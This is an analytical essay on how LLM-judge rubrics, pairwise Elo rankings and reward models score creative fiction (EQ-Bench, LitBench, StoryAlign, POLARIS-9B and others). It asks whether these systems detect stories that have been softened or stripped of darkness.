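The table shows the marks for two stories by DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. In "The Azra Gambit", a smooth official offers a Mars settler protection in return for control of his mine's output. In "Darkroom Revelations", two art students fall for each other while developing photographs.

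| Criterion | The Azra Gambit | Darkroom Revelations |
|---|---|---|
| **Merits** | | |
| Adherence to Instructions | 18 | 18 |
| Believable Character Actions | 15 | 17 |
| Nuanced Characters | 12 | 16 |
| Consistent Voice/Tone of Writing | 15 | 18 |
| Imagery and Descriptive Quality | 15 | 17 |
| Elegant Prose | 13 | 17 |
| Emotionally Engaging | 13 | 18 |
| Emotionally Complex | 10 | 16 |
| Coherent | 18 | 19 |
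| Well-earned Lightness or Darkness | 14 | 16 |
| Sentences Flow Naturally | 15 | 18 |
| Overall Reader Engagement | 14 | 18 |
| Overall Impression | 14 | 17 |
| **Faults** | | |
| Meandering | 4 | 4 |
| Weak Dialogue | 8 | 5 |
| Tell-Don't-Show | 11 | 5 |
| Unsurprising or Uncreative | 12 | 8 |
| Amateurish | 8 | 4 |
| Purple Prose | 8 | 6 |
| Overwrought | 9 | 6 |
| Incongruent Ending Positivity | 3 | 7 |
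| Unearned Transformations | 3 | 7 |
| **Published score out of 100** | **68.2** | **80.2** |

The published scores can be reproduced by subtracting each fault mark from 20, adding the results to the merit marks, and dividing by the maximum of 440:

score = 100 × (merits + (180 − faults)) / 440

For "The Azra Gambit", the merits add up to 186 and the faults to 66. The faults are reverse-scored, which turns 66 into 114 and gives a total of 300, or 68.2 out of 100. The total for "Darkroom Revelations" is 353, or 80.2. Both results match the reported scores, so the 22 criteria evidently have equal weight, and one mark on any of them is worth 0.23 points.

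Darkness therefore has very little effect on the score. If the judge had given "The Azra Gambit" 20 for Well-earned Lightness or Darkness instead of 14, the story's overall score would have risen from 68.2 to 69.5. Even going from 0 to 20 on that criterion would add only 4.5 points to the overall score. Prose style counts for much more, because at least five criteria are about it (imagery, elegance, flow, purple prose and overwrought writing), and together they are worth 22.7 points. No criterion is specifically about moral ambiguity. The nearest are Nuanced Characters and Emotionally Complex, but a story can do well on both while making it clear who was in the wrong.

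### What the two criteria can detect

A cheerful story can get full marks for Well-earned Lightness or Darkness, so the criterion doesn't register when darkness is missing. "Darkroom Revelations" got 16, two more than "The Azra Gambit", although it ends with the students admiring their spoiled prints together and "The Azra Gambit" ends with the threat of war. Rewarding light stories is reasonable, since a romance can earn its sweetness, and the one about neighbours who fall in love through notes about slugs would deserve a 20.

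Incongruent Ending Positivity is more promising because it penalises an ending that is happier than the rest of the story warrants, as many softened stories have. The judge gave the romance a 7 for this fault and the Mars story a 3, a difference worth 0.9 points. In its written analysis of the romance, it also criticised a joke about a "sexuality crisis" for settling the narrator's confusion "a bit glibly". An LLM judge can therefore detect that a story resolves something too quickly, though this one still gave the romance 80.2.

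The difficulty is that this criterion compares the ending with the story before it, not with the story the writer wanted. There are several ways to soften the story of the man who betrays his brother and gets away with it:

- He enjoys the stolen farm for a thousand words and then suddenly confesses. The ending doesn't fit, and the judge should mark it down heavily.
- He sleeps badly from the second paragraph on, so the confession is well prepared. The judge has much less to object to.
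- He never really betrays his brother, because the sale turns out to have been a misunderstanding about a deed. The happy ending fits perfectly.

The more thoroughly a model softens the story, the less likely this criterion is to catch it.

Adherence to Instructions could still catch all three, because the judge reads the prompt, which the experts who administered the TTCW didn't have. Suppose the brother story otherwise gets the same marks as "Darkroom Revelations". If the judge takes 10 marks off Adherence to Instructions because the story ignores the request, the score falls from 80.2 to 78.0. If the judge also adds 10 marks each to Incongruent Ending Positivity and Unearned Transformations, the score falls to 73.4, a noticeable penalty. But a judge who likes the confession might not add those marks.

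These are calculations about what the rubric allows, not findings about what a judge really does.

### How the ranking works

Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* describes the Elo score, which comes from pairwise comparisons, as the leaderboard's primary metric, rather than the rubric score. Elo ratings come from chess and, like the Bradley-Terry model, turn wins and losses into a score for each competitor.

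The rubric scores provide a first estimate of each model's rating. The LLM judge then compares stories by models with similar ratings, picks a winner on each of several criteria, and marks the size of each win with one to five plus signs. A rating program gives bigger wins more weight, and the process repeats until the ratings settle. Two ratings are fixed to keep the scale steady: DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and Ministral 3B, a much weaker model, at 200.

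The second stage addresses a problem in the previous version of the benchmark, where the judge's scores for the top models had become too close to separate them. It is often easier to say which of two good stories is better than to decide whether one deserves an 82 or an 83.

But the pairwise stage has its own list of nine criteria, which the Qiita guide reproduces:

- character authenticity and insight
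- interest and originality
- writing quality
- coherence
- following the prompt
- world and atmosphere
- avoiding clichés
- avoiding flowery, show-off vocabulary
- avoiding gratuitous metaphor

This list omits the rubric's two criteria about light and dark. They affect the final ranking only by helping to decide which models are compared first. A judge could still reward a bleak ending as original or penalise it as a cliché, but nothing directs it to consider whether an ending is too happy.

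The pairwise judge may not see the endings. EQ-Bench cuts outputs to 4,000 characters so that longer stories don't win on length alone. This cut presumably applies to the pairwise stage, because the rubric judge quotes the last lines of both sample stories, which are well over the limit. The sample prompts ask for 1,000 words, usually 5,500 to 6,000 characters, so a judge that saw only the first 4,000 would miss roughly the last third. It would then receive the same text for two versions of the brother story that differ only in the final scene.

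The benchmark described in Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* has also moved from scores on a fixed scale to ratings from pairwise comparisons. In the original version, models had to work ten assigned elements into a short story, and a panel of LLM judges scored the result from 0 to 10. The final leaderboard on that scale, from August 2025, covered 50 models. Epoch AI, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", warns that the old and new results can't be combined. Without a fixed scale, judges can no longer mark every story down for the same omission.

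### Biases the benchmark admits to

EQ-Bench is fairly open about its judge's faults. Wombatech quotes its list of known biases, and the Qiita guide summarises others. Several of these biases are relevant to how much a model gains by avoiding risk.

The clearest warning is about what EQ-Bench calls "smut bias", the judge's tendency to punish erotica severely. A model loses marks for writing about this risky subject, rather than just earning no credit for it. However, neither summary gives a figure for the penalty or describes an experiment behind it. A judge that penalizes erotica also may not penalize murder or betrayal. The warning is best read as a maintainer's experience of one kind of content.

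The list also includes a possible positivity bias, meaning that the judge might favour a light tone over a dark one or the reverse. Its direction is given as unknown, which matters because the direction decides whether the test ignores missing darkness or rewards it. A polite, carefully trained model might prefer cheerful stories, but it might also have learned that serious fiction is gloomy and give extra marks to stories with dark subjects.

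Two other biases could indirectly help mild stories. The judge may give higher scores to its own writing and to the stock phrases that LLMs overuse. If machine-written stories tend to be tidy, a judge that favors machine-like prose will often score tidy stories higher, even if their endings don't directly affect the score. EQ-Bench doesn't correct the scores for self-preference.

All these biases depend on which model is the judge, and EQ-Bench has changed judges more than once. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Spoiler Alert* that Claude Sonnet 4 had recently replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge. The rubric scores were up to date but most of the Elo scores were not, so the ranking mixed the two judges' preferences. The sample pages now name a third rubric judge, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Any advantage from self-preference may therefore have moved from Anthropic's models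 to Z.ai's.

The new judge has rescored at least some older models. EQ-Bench's page for GPT-4.1 mini also lists GLM-5.3 as the judge, with a score of 53.2 for that model's version of "The Azra Gambit". This score can be compared with the 68.2 for DeepSeek-R1 because the same judge gave both, but neither can be fairly compared with scores from Claude Sonnet 4.

Researchers who borrow the benchmark may choose yet another judge. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7. It prints a judge prompt under EQ-Bench's name with four criteria and a single creativity score from 1 to 100, though a note underneath refers to the usual 22 criteria. The top level for originality requires "highly original, unpredictable twists", which might help a story where treachery goes unpunished. Two papers that report an "EQ-Bench score" can therefore have measured somewhat different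 things.

### The *New Yorker* stories

Sui and colleagues tested the rubric by having Claude Sonnet 4 use it to score 53 stories from *The New Yorker* and two sets of amateur stories. The *New Yorker* stories were 2,000 to 3,000 words long and came from a collection published between 1945 and 2019. They averaged 78.6, below stories by the three frontier models the researchers highlighted: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (82.0), Claude Opus 4.6 (82.9) and GPT-5.2 (83.8). Newer models have since replaced all three.

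Sui and colleagues also picked out eight of the 22 criteria as related to tension. These include both criteria about light and dark, along with emotional engagement and complexity, reader engagement, surprise, meandering and unearned transformations. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two averages, assuming all criteria have equal weight.

| Stories | Number | All 22 criteria | The eight related to tension | The other 14 |
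|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (2,000–3,000 words) | 23 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| Ten top models (any length) | 320 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| *The New Yorker* | 53 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 78.7 |
| Tell Me a Story (selected amateur stories) | 41 | 60.9 | 55.9 | 63.8 |
| StoryStar (unselected amateur stories) | 31 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 46.7 |

Sui and colleagues conclude that the rubric must be missing something, because they find it implausible that a model writing in a single pass could surpass professional authors who revise for months and then get past the magazine's editors. They think the rubric misses tension and rewards what models already do well, such as writing fluent prose and following instructions.

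The models' lead is less certain than it looks. The paper gives the *New Yorker* average a 95% confidence interval of ±4.3 points in one place and ±2.8 in another. The margin of error for a difference between two averages is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. With the wider interval, GPT-5.2 leads by 5.2 ± 4.6 points, Opus by 4.3 ± 4.5 and Sonnet by 3.4 ± 4.7, so only GPT-5.2's lead is clearly above zero. With the narrower interval, all three leads are above zero, though Sonnet's only barely.

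The *New Yorker* stories also weren't written in response to the benchmark's prompts. One criterion is Adherence to Instructions, and it's hard to say what a fair mark would be for a John Updike story that had no instructions. If the judge gave the models 18 for this and the magazine's stories 0, that alone would account for 4.1 points, more than Sonnet's whole lead. It can't directly explain GPT-5.2's lead, because GPT-5.2 is 5.5 points ahead on the eight criteria related to tension, which don't include adherence. But the judge might still have marked a story down on every criterion because it seemed off the subject.

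Length doesn't explain the result either, since LLM judges tend to give longer texts higher marks and the models' stories were mostly much shorter, with a median of 1,102 words. Self-preference doesn't explain the highest score, because the judge was a Claude model and an OpenAI model came first.

It remains unclear whether the *New Yorker* stories really are better. We shouldn't simply assume they are, because any test that disagreed would then have to be wrong. For older models, there is good evidence that the human writing is better, both from the TTCW's experts and from the trained writers who compared human passages with those of prompted models. But none of those experts read GPT-5.2's stories. I expect most of them would still choose the magazine's, though nobody in this study asked them.

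The judge placed the *New Yorker* stories far above both sets of amateur stories, so it can recognise good writing to some extent. At the top of the scale, however, it did not place the published stories clearly ahead of the models' stories. If we assume only that the published stories have more moral difficulty, as the *StoryScope* comparison of published and machine-written fiction would suggest, then they received little visible credit for it under the rubric.

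The breakdown by criteria supports this. For the *New Yorker* stories, the eight criteria related to tension and the other 14 have nearly the same average (78.4 and 78.7). The same is true of GPT-5.2 (83.9 and 84.5). One explanation is a halo effect, in which a judge forms a general impression and marks every quality to match. The marks for "Darkroom Revelations" also fit this pattern, with every merit between 16 and 19 and every fault between 4 and 8. A criterion about darkness adds little to a rubric if its score mainly reflects the judge's overall impression.

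The selected amateur stories are an exception. They scored about eight points lower on the tension criteria than on the rest, so those criteria can sometimes detect a separate weakness. The *New Yorker* stories also scored higher than both amateur sets on all eight, including the two about light and dark. An average over eight criteria could hide a difference on one of them. Separate averages for the models on Incongruent Ending Positivity would be particularly useful, because their tidy endings should lower their scores on it.

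### When the plot becomes less predictable

Sui and colleagues also gave the same three models the same 32 EQ-Bench prompts, first with no help and then with a detailed plan of what each scene should reveal or hold back and how the stakes should rise. By the researchers' own measure, in which a model tries to guess the ending as the story unfolds, the planned stories gave away much less in their final fifth.

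| Model | Rubric score without a plan | Rubric score with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.9 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 81.2 |

None of the changes in rubric score was statistically significant. Sui and colleagues take this as good news, because the extra tension didn't lower the models' scores. It also suggests that the rubric doesn't respond strongly to how predictable the ending is. With only 32 stories in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points, and Sonnet's score may have improved.

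This is evidence about predictability, which is only loosely connected to darkness, since a tragedy can be predictable from the first page. Still, a reader expects an ending like the brother's confession after several paragraphs of insomnia, and a judge that penalized predictability could also mark it down for that.

Sui and colleagues suspect that LLM judges respond to surface signs of drama, such as urgent language and characters who name their emotions, without checking whether the story holds anything back. If so, a softened story could score well. The guilty brother can lie awake in terror and weep on the drive to the farm, which fills the text with dread and shame even though nothing irreversible happens. A story in which the brother calmly eats his dinner shows far fewer of these signs and could score lower.

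### Whether LLM judges agree with people

The content of a rubric would matter less if LLM judges shared the tastes of good readers. The TTCW's experts objected to moralistic endings even though no question was specifically about them, and an LLM with similar tastes might do the same. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared LLMs with the experts by turning each of the 14 questions into a detailed prompt and having three LLMs answer them. The models' answers barely correlated with the experts'.

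Reporting only the percentage of matching answers could have hidden this. The experts answered "yes" about 38% of the time, so a judge that always answered "no" would match them on about 62% of the answers, but its kappa would be zero.

These models were from 2023, and current ones may do better. But the result shows that a model can write a fluent, plausible assessment of a story without matching the experts' judgment. The analyses in EQ-Bench's samples are sensible and specific, but the scores given with them may still differ from an editor's.

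LLMs do better when the question is narrower. In their work on tension, Sui and colleagues had three people and a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether 600 predicted endings matched what happened in six stories. The model agreed with the majority of the people 68.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.36. Two people agreed with each other 70.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. The model therefore agreed with the people almost as often as they agreed with one another, though neither level of agreement was very high. In *StoryScope*, where the questions were about features of the story such as its characters and ending, agreement was much higher, at 0.84.

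This difference is useful for detecting softening. An LLM will probably answer "Does the man confess?" correctly because the answer is on the page, but "Is the darkness well earned?" requires taste. EQ-Bench relies mostly on questions of taste, and agreement on questions about what is on the page is no evidence that its judge answers questions of taste as a good reader would.

A rubric can also leave out darkness when the judges are people. For Hemingway-bench, Surge AI collected more than 5,000 blind comparisons from human judges, who also scored eight qualities: implicit intent, creativity, writing quality, truthfulness, coherence, instruction following, verbosity and humour. Darkness has no score of its own, although humour does. Implicit intent might cover a writer who obviously wants a bleak story without saying so, but only if the judge recognises that wish.

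Some researchers respond to poor agreement by dropping the questions that cause it. *CreativityPrism* does this with the TTCW, which makes sense if the aim is a score that other people can reproduce. The questions about endings, perspective and subtext meet its kappa cut-off of 0.4.

But the cut-off also removes other questions that bear on darkness. Emotional Flexibility, with a kappa of 0.32, is the question most likely to count against a story with no grief or anger in it. Character Development (0.31) could expose a one-dimensional villain. Structural Flexibility, which covers surprising but fitting turns, just misses the cut-off at 0.39. With only 48 stories, the difference between 0.39 and 0.40 is surely noise.

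*CreativityPrism* also requires the LLM judge to pass a separate check on each question, which could narrow the test further. If the LLM can't recognise a quality that experts agree about, the filter drops the question. Suppose experts reliably noticed that a narrator was excusing his own cruelty, but the LLM took him at his word. Removing the question about this would improve the test's agreement with experts and make the remaining scores look more trustworthy, but a model that never wrote such narrators would no longer lose a mark for it.

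## Judges trained on reader preferences, and models trained on judges' scores

A rubric lists what an LLM judge should look for, but a reward model learns this from readers' choices between pairs of texts. Developers usually add a final layer to a language model so that it gives a whole text a single score. During training, the model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict from the two scores which text the reader preferred. Training raises the preferred text's score and lowers the other's if the prediction is wrong, but changes very little when the prediction is confidently right.

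The training data doesn't include the reasons a story won, so what the model learns about darkness depends on what darkness correlates with in the data. If readers prefer endings where a betrayal goes unpunished to endings with a confession, in many pairs that are otherwise equal, the model will learn to score the unpunished endings higher. It may learn the same thing if the bleak stories come from better writers, and the opposite if most of the violent ones come from bad writers. The model could predict the votes well in all these cases, so it matters whose choices the data records.

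### Reddit votes

LitBench uses votes from a Reddit forum where users post stories in answer to prompts. Fein and colleagues kept stories with at least 10 votes and paired them only if the vote counts differed by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer. The winner was still the longer story in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. They filtered by votes, length and date, but not by subject, so they didn't deliberately exclude dark fiction.

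Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. The best reward models trained on the Reddit pairs reached 78%, including a standard model that outputs a score and a generative one that writes its verdict as text, either "A" or "B". When the researchers trained generative models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, accuracy fell to 72%.

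To find out what the voters liked, Fein and colleagues used a small neural network to break the differences between paired stories into features. An LLM put the features into words, and a simple statistical model estimated how each one affected a story's chances. These are some of the results:

| Feature | Effect on winning | Share of pairs where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The protagonist's detailed thoughts and feelings | +0.178 | 27.0% |
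| Dialogue with wit, irony or dark humour | +0.139 | 12.1% |
| Warm depictions of close family | +0.107 | 26.4% |
| Abrupt shift from despair to hope | −0.073 | 5.1% |
| Vivid pain, illness or death | −0.054 | 4.3% |

The bonus for family warmth and the penalty for vivid suffering suggest that voters prefer mild fiction. But they also disliked sudden shifts from despair to hope, which might count against a story in which a brother enjoys the stolen farm for a thousand words and then confesses. The effects are small, and the statistical model picked the winner only 61.2% of the time. Vivid suffering is also only one kind of darkness, and the brother's contented dinner is dark without it.

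In the two pairs of stories printed in the paper, voters preferred the darker story once and the lighter one once. When the prompt asked for a two-sentence story that would make the reader cry, they chose a bereaved man who sees no way back to the woman he has lost over a man whose first love returns. Voters evidently accepted despair when the prompt called for it. When the prompt asked for a very short story with a twist, they chose a singer who turns out to be in the shower over a killing in an asylum.

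The reward model's scores only weakly predicted readers' preferences between machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared these, they preferred the one the model had scored higher only 56.4% of the time. On 144 pairs in a set named after *Art or Artifice?*, the study that introduced the TTCW, the model got 68 right, no better than chance. A model that predicts Reddit votes can't be assumed to score down the moralistic endings that the experts objected to.

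### Trained annotators

WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset in *Beyond Correctness*, contains scores from 11 annotators who trained for eight hours to rate texts from 0 to 3. A competent but predictable text gets 2, and a creative one fit for publication gets 3. This is the label most likely to catch blandness, because competent writing loses a point for being predictable. However, a story can be surprising and still avoid anything dark.

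The dataset has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. For each pair, at least two of three annotators had to agree on the better text, with a gap of at least one point. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length, to test whether reward models could recognise good writing without those clues. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that such models mainly learn to detect errors.

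The result has two weaknesses. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, so length remains a clue to which text was preferred. Also, the English results for two of the four models are identical in seven of the eight genre groups and in the overall average. This looks like a copying error, so the exact figure of 52.7% is doubtful.

Generative reward models did better, but the headline figure of 81.8% is one model's score on the English pairs. That model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The researchers attribute the better results to the models writing out an assessment before deciding. A standard model has to reduce everything to one number, whereas a generative one can first write, for example, that the prose is elegant but the ending is predictable, and then weigh the two.

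Reasoning plausibly helps the best model, but it can't be the whole explanation. Two of the generative models are the same size and both reason before answering, yet they scored 56.8% and 81.8% in English. General-purpose LLMs that reason at length had no consistent advantage as judges, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English. In LitBench, written reasoning made the verdicts worse. The best model's starting point or training data may matter as much as its reasoning.

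*Beyond Correctness* breaks accuracy down into only eight broad genres, with all fiction in one of them. On English fiction, the reward models' accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 89.6%. A finer breakdown, with a separate category for horror, for example, would need more data to be useful. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the group has only 11 pairs, so one changed verdict would move a model's accuracy by nine points.

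### Stories assumed to be better

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, trained a reward model called StoryReward on 93,729 pairs. Few of the labels come from readers:

| Number of pairs | Story labelled better | Story labelled worse |
|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 | A human story with more readers | A similar human story with fewer readers |
| About 30,000 | A human story | An LLM's rewrite of it |
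| About 10,000 | A story by an LLM that had seen a human version | A story by an LLM that had not |
| The rest, about 48,000 | One that an LLM judge preferred, or that a larger model wrote | The other machine-written story |

The second and third kinds rest on the assumption that human writing, or writing guided by it, is better. The researchers checked this assumption on only 20 examples of each kind. The readership figures measure how many people read a story, not how many liked it.

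The rewrites are the most relevant to darkness. Some of the instructions told the LLM to change the emotional tone while keeping the events, or to change only the final scene and outcome, much like the two versions of the brother story. If a human writer had the man enjoy his dinner and the LLM made him confess, StoryReward would learn to score the dinner higher, and it would learn the reverse if the human wrote the confession. Xia and colleagues don't report which way the outcomes usually changed, so we don't know which kind of ending the rewrites taught the model to favor overall. The direction could matter a good deal, because replacing the rewrites with ordinary machine-written pairs lowered the model's accuracy from 75.0% to 69.9%, a larger drop than from replacing either of the other kinds tested.

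The researchers also had GPT-4o check all the human-written stories for sensitive content such as violence, and it flagged none, which is hard to believe of a large collection of popular fiction. StoryReward had almost no human-written violence to learn from if the check was accurate, and an unknown amount if it wasn't.

Their benchmark has 1,133 prompts with four stories each, so guessing the best story would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o was the best existing judge at 66.3%, and the better version of StoryReward reached 75.0%. For 509 of the prompts, the right answer is a human-written story that annotators confirmed as the best of the four. For the others, LLMs ranked the stories and people checked the rankings. When the LLMs disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories instead.

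Existing reward models did worse when the right answer was a human story. Some scored well below 25% overall, so they consistently preferred the wrong stories. Since human stories tend to have more morally ambivalent protagonists, as *StoryScope* found, this could mean that reward models favour stories with less ambivalent ones. But style or the instructions could also explain the result. Xia and colleagues told the LLMs whose stories competed with the human ones to write compassionate prose and include moments of relief. The human writers had no such instructions, so a reward model that scores warmth highly would tend to get these items wrong.

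*StoryAlign* reports accuracy for five qualities, including creativity and coherence, but not by genre. LitBench has no genre breakdown. An overall figure can hide a serious failure with dark fiction. If one pair in 20 depends on whether a story is dark enough, a reward model could get all of those pairs wrong and 82% of the rest right, and its overall accuracy would still be about 78%.

### From a score to a writing habit

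A judge's blind spots matter more when developers use its scores for training. The model writes several stories for a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write stories like the higher-scoring ones. Over many rounds, small differences in score can change how the model usually writes.

In a simplified version, a model writes two stories at a time and learns to imitate whichever wins. Let *p* be the share of its stories that are dark, and *q* the chance that a dark story beats a mild one. The share in the next round is

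*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

The first term covers pairs where both stories are dark, and the second covers mixed pairs in which the dark story wins. If 20% of the stories are dark at first and *q* is 50%, the share stays at 20% on average. If *q* is 40%, it falls to 17% after one round, 8% after five and under 3% after ten.

Training a model on a judge's scores can make dark stories disappear even if the judge ignores darkness, because darkness may be correlated with qualities the judge does score. For example, the model's dark stories might be clumsier because it has had less training on them, and so win only 40% of the time. They would then disappear as a side effect of training for better prose. If the dark stories happened to be better written, they would become more common instead.

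Even with *q* at 50%, the share of dark stories can rise or fall by chance, and the score does nothing to correct it. If a model writes five stories per prompt and 20% of its stories are dark, about a third of the groups will have no dark story (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The judge can't reward darkness in those groups, even if it would score a dark story highly.

In the stronger case, the judge scores mild stories above dark ones even when the prose is equally good. A dark story then wins only if its writing is better by enough to outweigh the penalty for darkness. Either kind of judge could lead a model to stop writing unpunished betrayals, so that change alone doesn't show which kind was used in training.

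### POLARIS-9B

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on scores from an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash. The judge gave up to 100 points for six strengths, including voice and thematic and emotional richness, and took off up to 151 for ten faults. It could also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the list didn't cover. Some of the faults are signs of playing safe, such as generic language, predictability and over-explanation (which tends to reduce moral ambiguity). Taking off points for these could counter any pressure to play safe that came from having more points to lose than to gain.

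The model wrote five stories for each prompt, and the researchers added a published human story as a sixth. The training method, called group relative policy optimisation, turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − average of the model's five scores) / their standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce a text, and a negative one makes it less likely. The human story's advantage was multiplied by at most 0.4. If the model's stories averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the human story scored 0.60, its advantage would be reduced from 4 to at most 1.6.

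The human story can supply something that all the machine versions lack. If all five machine versions of the brother story end in confession, their scores provide no information about any other ending. A sixth, human-written version in which the man prospers can still pull the model towards that ending if the judge scores it above the average. About 13% of the 1,388 human stories came from horror, weird or gothic anthologies, so the set included some suitable material.

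Very short stories could get inflated scores because they had less text in which to find faults, so the researchers scaled the reward by length. In earlier runs, models trained on the rubric's strengths also consistently produced purple prose, so the researchers added overwrought language to the list of faults. This is evidence that training can shift a quality the score doesn't measure, though the paper gives no figures for how far it shifted. The new penalty didn't eliminate the purple prose, as the scores below show. GPT-5.4 gave these scores on 180 prompts that were not used in training, using the criteria of EQ-Bench's test for longer stories.

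| Criterion (0 to 20) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Well-earned lightness or darkness | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| Coherent | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Nuanced characters | 9.4 | 12.6 |
| Compelling plot | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| Faithful to the prompt | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| Emotionally engaging | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative (a fault) | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Purple prose (a fault) | 15.5 | 14.5 |

Of the six strengths, the one about lightness and darkness improved most. That is the opposite of what we would expect if the stories were becoming blander, but it doesn't show that they became darker. A light story can score well on this criterion, and a halo effect may have raised every mark. The paper's main comparisons cover quality, coherence and length, not unhappy endings or unresolved moral questions, so they can't show whether there is a loop in which training on judges' scores makes fiction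 blander. Asking *StoryScope*'s questions about the stories from before and after training would be a much better test.

Two human annotators also rated stories without knowing which model had written them. POLARIS-9B won 67.5% of comparisons with the original model, with ties counted as half a win. The annotators praised its voice and atmosphere but often found the language too heavy. One prompt asked for an extremely scary ghost story, and POLARIS-9B wrote about measuring rooms by "latency". One annotator gave the story an overall rating of 4 and called it deeply creative. The other gave it 1 and complained that it was neither scary nor a ghost story. The automatic score was 83 out of 100. Because the annotators disagreed, this is only weak evidence that automatic scoring can miss a story's failure to frighten.

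The clearest case of a score rewarding an absence is in how style is scored. In EQ-Bench's test for longer stories, the official formula gives forced poetry or metaphor five times the weight of any other criterion and makes the penalty steeper. Rajendhran and colleagues had trained another copy of Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the human stories, without a judge, and it wrote incoherent text. It got only 15.4 of 120 points for the six strengths, compared with 61.1 for the original model. But because it hardly used metaphors, it got roughly 88 of 100 points for avoiding forced ones, while the original got about 3.

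| Model | Official formula | All criteria weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 32.2 | 42.6 |
| Copy trained to imitate | 41.9 | 26.0 |
| POLARIS-9B | 45.7 | 59.8 |

The official formula ranked the incoherent copy above the original and close to POLARIS-9B. The researchers used equal weights instead and didn't train any of these models on the official formula. Training on it would reward a model for avoiding stylistic risk, even if its characters and plots got worse.

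## Changing a story on purpose to see whether its score moves

The most direct way to find out whether a test detects a quality is to remove it from a story and score the story again. Several researchers have altered texts to see how LLM judges respond, but they changed the style, suspense or emotional tone rather than, for example, whether a betrayal goes unpunished. Their results are therefore more useful for designing such an experiment than for learning whether judges detect missing darkness.

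### Plainer prose

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took five famous passages, including the openings of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, and made each one worse by hand in six ways. DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of 10 in five runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored them once. The table shows how many points the passages lost on average.

| Change to the passage | Loss with DeepSeek R1 | Loss with QwQ |
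|---|---|---|
| Plainer words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Varied sentences made short and uniform | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Author's voice made generic | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Complex sentences broken up | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The judges clearly noticed when the prose got worse, but the averages hide large differences between authors. With DeepSeek, a generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by only 0.4. There were only five passages, so a different choice of authors could have changed the order of the table. The paper's confidence intervals don't account for this, because they treat the 25 scores as if they came from 25 different passages, not five.

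Of the changes tested here, using plainer words comes closest to softening. In the Morrison passage, "spiteful" became "mean" and "venom" became "anger", which are milder as well as simpler, and the score fell by about half a point. That is consistent with a judge whose scores barely change when language is softened. But the house in *Beloved* is still haunted in every version, so the experiment can't show how the score would change if the story itself became less dark.

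DeepSeek's explanations often praised precise vocabulary, but changing the vocabulary hardly affected its scores. Similarly, a judge might praise a story's moral complexity but give the story nearly the same score if that complexity were removed.

The changes also overlap, because it is difficult to change only one thing about a passage. It is hard to make sentences short and uniform without breaking up complex ones, so the two largest losses apart from voice may partly reflect the same damage. Even the "plainer words" version of the Morrison passage, as the paper prints it, drops the clause about the children.

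### Gloomy nonsense and cheerful answers

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reported in March 2026 on a test by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig started with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He wrote many variations using references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate their literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

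Heilig found that versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. The report doesn't give the scores, so the size of the effect is unclear, and the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

Much of this nonsense is gloomy. Another phrase in the same example describes something haemorrhaging, and film noir is a dark genre. A judge that favours such text might score a story higher for containing words associated with despair, whether or not anything terrible happens in it. But the reported examples mix gloom with jargon and general oddness, and any of these could have raised the ratings. To separate them, someone would need to test equally strange sentences about cheerful subjects.

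The result doesn't contradict Moëll's, because Heilig used different models and added elaborate words instead of removing them. Fancy vocabulary might also raise the score of a flat passage more than that of one that is already well written. Human readers could be fooled too. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, told AFP that it wasn't clear to him that people are so very different. Having editors rate the same sentences would help settle that.

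Heilig's work suggests that judges favour gloom, while some research on LLM judges suggests the opposite. A preference for one emotional tone is called sentiment bias. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes it as a tendency to favour cheerful or neutral responses over negative or fearful ones. *BiasScope* (2026) defines it more broadly, as a preference for either positive or negative sentiment. EQ-Bench's list of known biases doesn't specify a direction either.

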